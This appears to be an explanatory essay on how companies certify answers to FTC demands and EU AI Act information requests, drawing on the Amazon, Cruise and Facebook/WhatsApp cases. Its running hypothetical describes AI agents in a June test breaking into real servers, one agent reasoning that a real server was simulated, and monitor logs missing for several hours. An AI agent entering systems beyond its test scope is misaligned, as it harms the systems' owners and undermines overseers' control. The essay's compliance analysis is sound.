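The person who signs an FTC certificate swears that the company has handed over everything the demand requires, apart from any exceptions it has explained. The signer does not vouch for the quality of the company's safety tests. A developer that answers the European Commission does not swear to its answer, but the Commission can fine it if the answer is incomplete, incorrect or misleading. No court appears to have ruled on a certificate about AI agents, so the cases below come from online shopping, robotaxis and a merger.

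### How the wording differs

| Response | Who signs | What the signature covers |
|---|---|---|
| Civil investigative demand (CID), documents | Anyone who knows the facts of the production | The company has produced all the required documents in its possession, custody or control |
| CID, written answers | Anyone responsible for answering the question | The company has submitted all the required information in its possession, custody, control or knowledge |
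| 6(b) order | An official who prepared the report or supervised its preparation | The report itself, which must explain any incomplete answer |
| EU request for information (RFI) | The developer's legal representative or its lawyer | No oath |
| Reply to the European Commission's preliminary findings | Someone with written proof of authority to act for the developer | No oath, but the reply must be "correct, complete and not misleading" |

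Because the second row includes the word "knowledge," written answers must also cover what staff remember. If the engineer on call during the invented developer's June test recalls that an agent also entered a second server, the U.S. Code requires a full answer to include that. Whoever signs the answers therefore needs to question staff as well as search the files.

The FTC's standard form combines the two promises. FTC (2019), a court filing against the Utah payment processor Complete Merchant Solutions, reproduces it. A single certificate covers documents, information and objects in the company's possession, custody, control or knowledge. If the company has withheld anything, it must have stated its objections and reasons. The signer can swear before a notary or sign a declaration under penalty of perjury.

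The form does not mention records that the company has lost or cannot reach. The FTC's 2025 order to chatbot companies is better on this point because it requires a company that cannot answer fully to explain "in what respects and why". A developer could include the same kind of explanation in a CID certificate. The statute lets the demand set the certificate's form, so the developer should agree on any changes with FTC staff first.

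In Europe, the proof of authority is required only later, when a developer replies to preliminary findings. The European Commission's implementing regulation requires an electronic signature on every document, but that signature is not an oath. If a lawyer sends an incomplete answer on the developer's behalf, the developer is still fully responsible for it.

### What a certificate does not cover

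A certificate for documents does not cover the quality of the developer's work or records that nobody made. If the hypothetical developer ran one careless test for hacking ability and produced every record of it, its certificate would still be true. If no one logged the agents' network connections in June, the developer has no log to produce, and its certificate can be accurate without mentioning the gap.

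The signer also doesn't vouch that what the documents say is accurate. For example, an agent may write in its reasoning that it is attacking a simulated server when the server is real. The signer certifies that the developer has handed over the transcript, not that the agent's reasoning was correct.

FTC demands can also come with a second form, a certification of regularly conducted activity. Its signer confirms that the company made and kept the records as part of its normal business, which can spare a witness from testifying about them later. For transcripts and logs, an engineer who knows how the software creates the files would be a better signer than a lawyer.

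Written answers carry more risk, because the signer swears that they are true. If staff have found four break-ins and a transcript that nobody has read shows a fifth, a sworn count of four leaves out information the developer has. An honest mistake is not perjury, which requires that the signer not believe the statement. But the developer would have to correct the answer, and the FTC might then doubt its other answers.

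A company may benefit from certifying promptly. Complete Merchant Solutions received its first demand from the FTC in August 2017. It ran some of the FTC's search terms incorrectly and left out others. It had largely finished producing its records a year later but never signed the certificate. The demand covered the period up to "full and complete compliance", and in 2019 the FTC was still asking for newer records under it. The company replied that it no longer had to comply. The FTC sent a second demand instead of continuing that argument, and went to court when the company refused to comply with that one too. A signed certificate would have given the company a clear date to support its claim that it no longer had to comply with the first demand.

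### Building a certificate from smaller statements

No one at a large developer has first-hand knowledge of every system that holds its records. The signer can ask the person responsible for each system to sign a statement about it, a practice known as sub-certification. Public companies do something similar when their chief executives certify financial reports. The FTC's form allows for this, since a certificate with more than one signer must identify which documents each was responsible for.

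For the June break-in, the signer might collect these statements:

| Statement from | What it should cover |
|---|---|
| The engineer who runs the transcript store | The dates it covers, when automatic deletion stopped, how many transcripts the engineer exported |
| The security lead | Which alerts and network logs exist, and any hours without data |
| The head of evaluations | Every test with a possible internet connection, including tests that staff abandoned |
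| The person who runs email and chat | Whose accounts the company collected, including those of people who have left |
| The lawyer supervising the review | The search method, the results of quality checks, and the number of documents withheld |
| The outside testing firm | What it keeps, what it sent, and anything it deleted or refused to send |
| The cloud provider | Which of its own logs it keeps, for how long, and whether it will share them |

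The statements are most useful when they give facts that someone can check. The signer learns very little from "The transcript store is complete", but can compare "I exported 4,112 transcripts for June" with the evaluation software's list of runs. If that list has 4,149 runs, 37 transcripts are missing and someone has to find out why.

The statements a signer collects may still contain errors. If each of the seven has a 95% chance of being right, and the errors are independent, there is about a 70% chance that all seven are right. The signer should therefore check the most important ones, which in this case are probably those about transcripts and network logs, since these records show what the agents did. For example, the signer could ask to see the transcript store's deletion settings.

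Contractors may refuse to sign anything, particularly if they could be liable for the incident. The person signing for the developer should then report the request and the refusal, since a court might still treat the contractor's records as the developer's own.

### A sample certificate

Suppose the June test ran on rented servers. The cloud provider has its own network logs and will not share them. The certificate could read:

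> 1. I am the head of security engineering at [Developer]. I supervised the collection of records for the demand dated 14 October 2026. I rely on my own knowledge and on the signed statements in Schedule A, which lists the documents that each person collected.
>
> 2. [Developer] has produced all the documents in its possession, custody or control that the demand requires, except for the privileged documents listed in Schedule B.
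>
> 3. This production does not include [Provider]'s network logs for the servers we rented. We have no copy, and our contract gives us no right to one. On 16 October we asked for the logs for 10 to 14 June, and [Provider] refused on 23 October. Its letter and the name of its legal contact are in Schedule C.
>
> 4. Our network monitor recorded nothing between 02:10 and 05:45 on 11 June. [Provider]'s logs may be the only record of the agents' connections during that time.
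>
> 5. We searched 212,000 transcripts with the software described in Schedule D. Our staff read 1,400 of them. I do not certify that the others contain no further incidents.
>
> I declare under penalty of perjury that the foregoing is true and correct. Executed on 12 November 2026.

If the developer does not control the provider's logs, paragraph 2 would be true without paragraph 3, but including paragraph 3 is still sensible. A judge might apply the practical-ability test and decide that the developer should have pressed harder for the logs, and the letters show what it tried. The FTC also learns from paragraph 3 whom to contact while the logs may still exist, so the developer should tell FTC staff about the refusal in October rather than waiting until it signs the certificate.

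Paragraph 4 may be the hardest for the company to accept because it draws attention to the failure of the company's own monitor. Without that paragraph, an investigator might assume that the missing logs only duplicated records the company had produced. Paragraph 5 avoids the problem of the unread fifth incident, as long as the written answer on the number of incidents describes the search the same way.

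### Penalties for false or incomplete answers

In the United States, the criminal penalties mostly require intent, and they can apply to the signer personally. The FTC's 2017 demand to Complete Merchant Solutions cited three of the laws in the table below: 15 U.S.C. § 50 and 18 U.S.C. §§ 1505 and 1519.

| Law | Conduct | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 18 U.S.C. § 1001 | Knowingly and wilfully making a materially false statement to the federal government | A fine and five years in prison |
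| 18 U.S.C. § 1621 (perjury) | Wilfully swearing to something material that the signer does not believe | A fine and five years in prison |
| 18 U.S.C. § 1505 | Corruptly obstructing a federal agency's proceeding | A fine and five years in prison |
| 18 U.S.C. § 1519 | Falsifying or destroying records to obstruct a federal investigation | A fine and 20 years in prison |
| 15 U.S.C. § 50 | Wilfully making a false statement in a report that the FTC Act requires | A $5,000 fine and three years in prison |
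| EU AI Act, Article 101 | Intentionally or negligently giving the Commission incorrect, incomplete or misleading information | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

A company official who signs a careless but honest certificate is therefore unlikely to go to prison. The mistake may still hurt the company in later litigation, as it did Amazon.

Under the European Commission's text of Article 101, the Commission can fine the developer but not the lawyer or manager who sent the answer. For a developer with €10 billion in turnover, the maximum fine would be €300 million. The Commission can also reopen a case that it closed on the basis of incomplete, incorrect or misleading information. The maximum fine for answers to national authorities about a finished AI system is lower, at €7.5 million or 1% of turnover according to Mondaq.

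California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act ban materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with some protection for statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. The maximum penalty for large developers in New York is $1 million for a first violation, the same as in California, and $3 million for later ones. In Texas, falsifying or withholding material to evade a consumer protection demand is a misdemeanour punishable by a fine of up to $5,000 and up to a year in jail.

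### Amazon's inaccurate certificate

The FTC began investigating in March 2021 whether Amazon had enrolled people in its Prime subscription without their clear consent. In October 2022 an Amazon lawyer certified under penalty of perjury that the company's responses were "complete and true", to the best of his knowledge, and that its privilege logs gave the basis for withholding documents.

The FTC sued Amazon in 2023 and then questioned its privilege claims. Amazon's outside lawyers defended the claims as the result of a thorough review. About a year later, Amazon dropped 91% of them and handed over 69,909 documents, more than twice the 29,998 it had produced during the whole investigation. Some of the documents reached the FTC after the deadline for exchanging evidence. In one document, an employee had added a lawyer to an email chain called "Prime Customer Confusion" to make it privileged.

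In July 2025 Judge John Chun found this conduct "tantamount to bad faith" (US District Court for the Western District of Washington, *Order Supplementing Order on Sanctions*, 2025). He noted that Amazon had withheld some of the documents since 2022, when its lawyer signed the certificate. The FTC got 90 more days to gather evidence. The court's *Order granting FTC's Motion for Sanctions* (2025) also required Amazon to pay the FTC's legal fees and costs for the extra work, and to get permission before using the late documents in its own favour.

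The judge gave Amazon and its counsel a general warning but did not otherwise punish the lawyer who had signed. Amazon settled the case that September for $2.5 billion, as Goodwin's *FTC Settles with Amazon over Enrollment and Cancellation Processes for Prime Memberships* (2025) reports, but that payment concerned its treatment of customers. The FTC now cites the inaccurate certificate as a warning in its guidance for businesses.

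The words "to the best of my knowledge" did not prevent the finding against Amazon. They may help protect a signer from a perjury charge, but they do not excuse a company if other employees knew the certification was wrong. An AI developer could make the same mistake if staff routinely copied lawyers into messages about agent incidents and the signer accepted the resulting privilege log without checking a sample.

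### Cruise's crash report

On 2 October 2023 a driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and knocked her into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet, causing serious injuries.

Cruise staff knew about the dragging by the next morning, but they left it out when they described the crash to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator. The company's written report also left it out. A law firm that Cruise hired to review its response found that staff had tried to show regulators the full video but had internet trouble, and that they had relied on the video instead of mentioning the dragging themselves. The firm did not find that Cruise had set out to deceive regulators.

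The government took a harsher view. In September 2024 Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million over its incomplete reports. In November it admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report to influence an investigation, and agreed to a $500,000 criminal fine under a deal that postponed prosecution. It had also settled with California's public utilities regulator for $112,500. California had suspended Cruise's driverless permits within weeks of the crash, and Cruise dismissed nine executives in December 2023. The lost permits and jobs probably mattered more than the fines.

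A report can be false even if every sentence in it is true, when it leaves out the most important fact. An AI developer would run a similar risk if it told a regulator that an agent had "lost its network connection during a test" and disclosed the break-in only in an attached transcript of 1,800 actions.

### Facebook's answer about WhatsApp

When Facebook bought WhatsApp in 2014, it told the European Commission that it could not reliably match users' accounts on the two services automatically. It gave this answer in its merger filing and again in reply to a request for information. In August 2016, WhatsApp announced that it might link users' phone numbers with their Facebook accounts. The Commission then found that the matching had been technically possible in 2014 and that Facebook staff had known this.

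In May 2017 the Commission fined Facebook €110 million for incorrect or misleading information. Facebook said its errors were not intentional, and the Commission took Facebook's cooperation into account. The merger approval stood because the Commission had not relied only on the incorrect answer. The merger rules capped fines at 1% of turnover for each infringement, compared with 3% under the AI Act.

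The case matters for AI developers because the incorrect answer was about what the company's technology could do. What staff know can count against the company even if the person who wrote the answer did not know it, so engineers should read technical answers before the company sends them.

### Should a named manager be liable?

The UK's *Online Safety Act 2023* offers another model, though it covers online services such as social media and search engines, so it would apply to an AI developer only through certain products. When Ofcom, the communications regulator, formally requests information, it can require the company to name a senior manager who could reasonably be expected to ensure that the company complies.

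If the company commits an offence by giving false information, destroying information, or encrypting it to stop Ofcom understanding it, the named manager also commits an offence if they failed to take all reasonable steps to prevent this. The manager can be imprisoned for up to two years, but can only be fined for a simple failure to comply. The company can commit the false information offence through recklessness, which is easier to prove than the intent needed for perjury.

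The UK rule is stricter than the American one about who is responsible. An American civil investigative demand (CID) allows anyone who knows the facts of the production to sign, so a company could choose a junior employee or an outside lawyer with no power over the engineers. The UK rule is looser in other ways, because Ofcom does not have to ask for a name, nobody swears an oath, and the information need only be accurate "in all material respects".

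The argument for personal liability is that it gives someone a strong reason to ask awkward questions. A manager who might go to prison is more likely to insist on seeing the deletion settings or to delay a response until the evaluation team has accounted for 37 missing transcripts. If only the company is liable, each team may assume another has checked.

The main objection is that a frightened signer will qualify everything. A regulator would learn little from a certificate full of phrases such as "to the extent reasonably practicable" and "based on information provided by others". Companies might also choose a signer who knows as little as possible, or hand over huge numbers of irrelevant records to be safe. Some capable people might refuse the job, particularly at an AI developer whose staff cannot read all its transcripts.

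The UK defence of reasonable steps partly meets this objection, since the manager does not have to guarantee that the search found everything. Naming someone with real authority also makes deliberate ignorance harder. But there is little evidence on whether the UK rule has improved companies' answers. Ofcom imposed its best-known penalties for inaccurate information on companies, under older rules for video platforms. Ofcom's *How to comply with the Online Safety Act* (2024) lists £1.05 million for the provider of OnlyFans and £1.875 million for TikTok. The OnlyFans provider had told Ofcom that its age-check software challenged anyone who looked under 23, when the setting was 20.

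American experience is also inconclusive. Under a 2019 settlement with the FTC, Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, must personally certify every quarter that the company is following its privacy programme, with civil and criminal penalties for a false certificate. In 2023 the FTC accused the company of breaching the settlement, which the company disputed. No one can know whether its record would have been worse without the certificates.

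Regulators can reduce hedging by asking about each qualification. According to Ofcom's *Online Safety Information Gathering Guidance*, if a company says informally that information is unavailable, Ofcom may use its formal powers to make the company confirm this. It may also require the company to obtain or create the information. The FTC could similarly ask the invented developer in writing which tests the 210,600 unread transcripts came from and why its staff had not read them.
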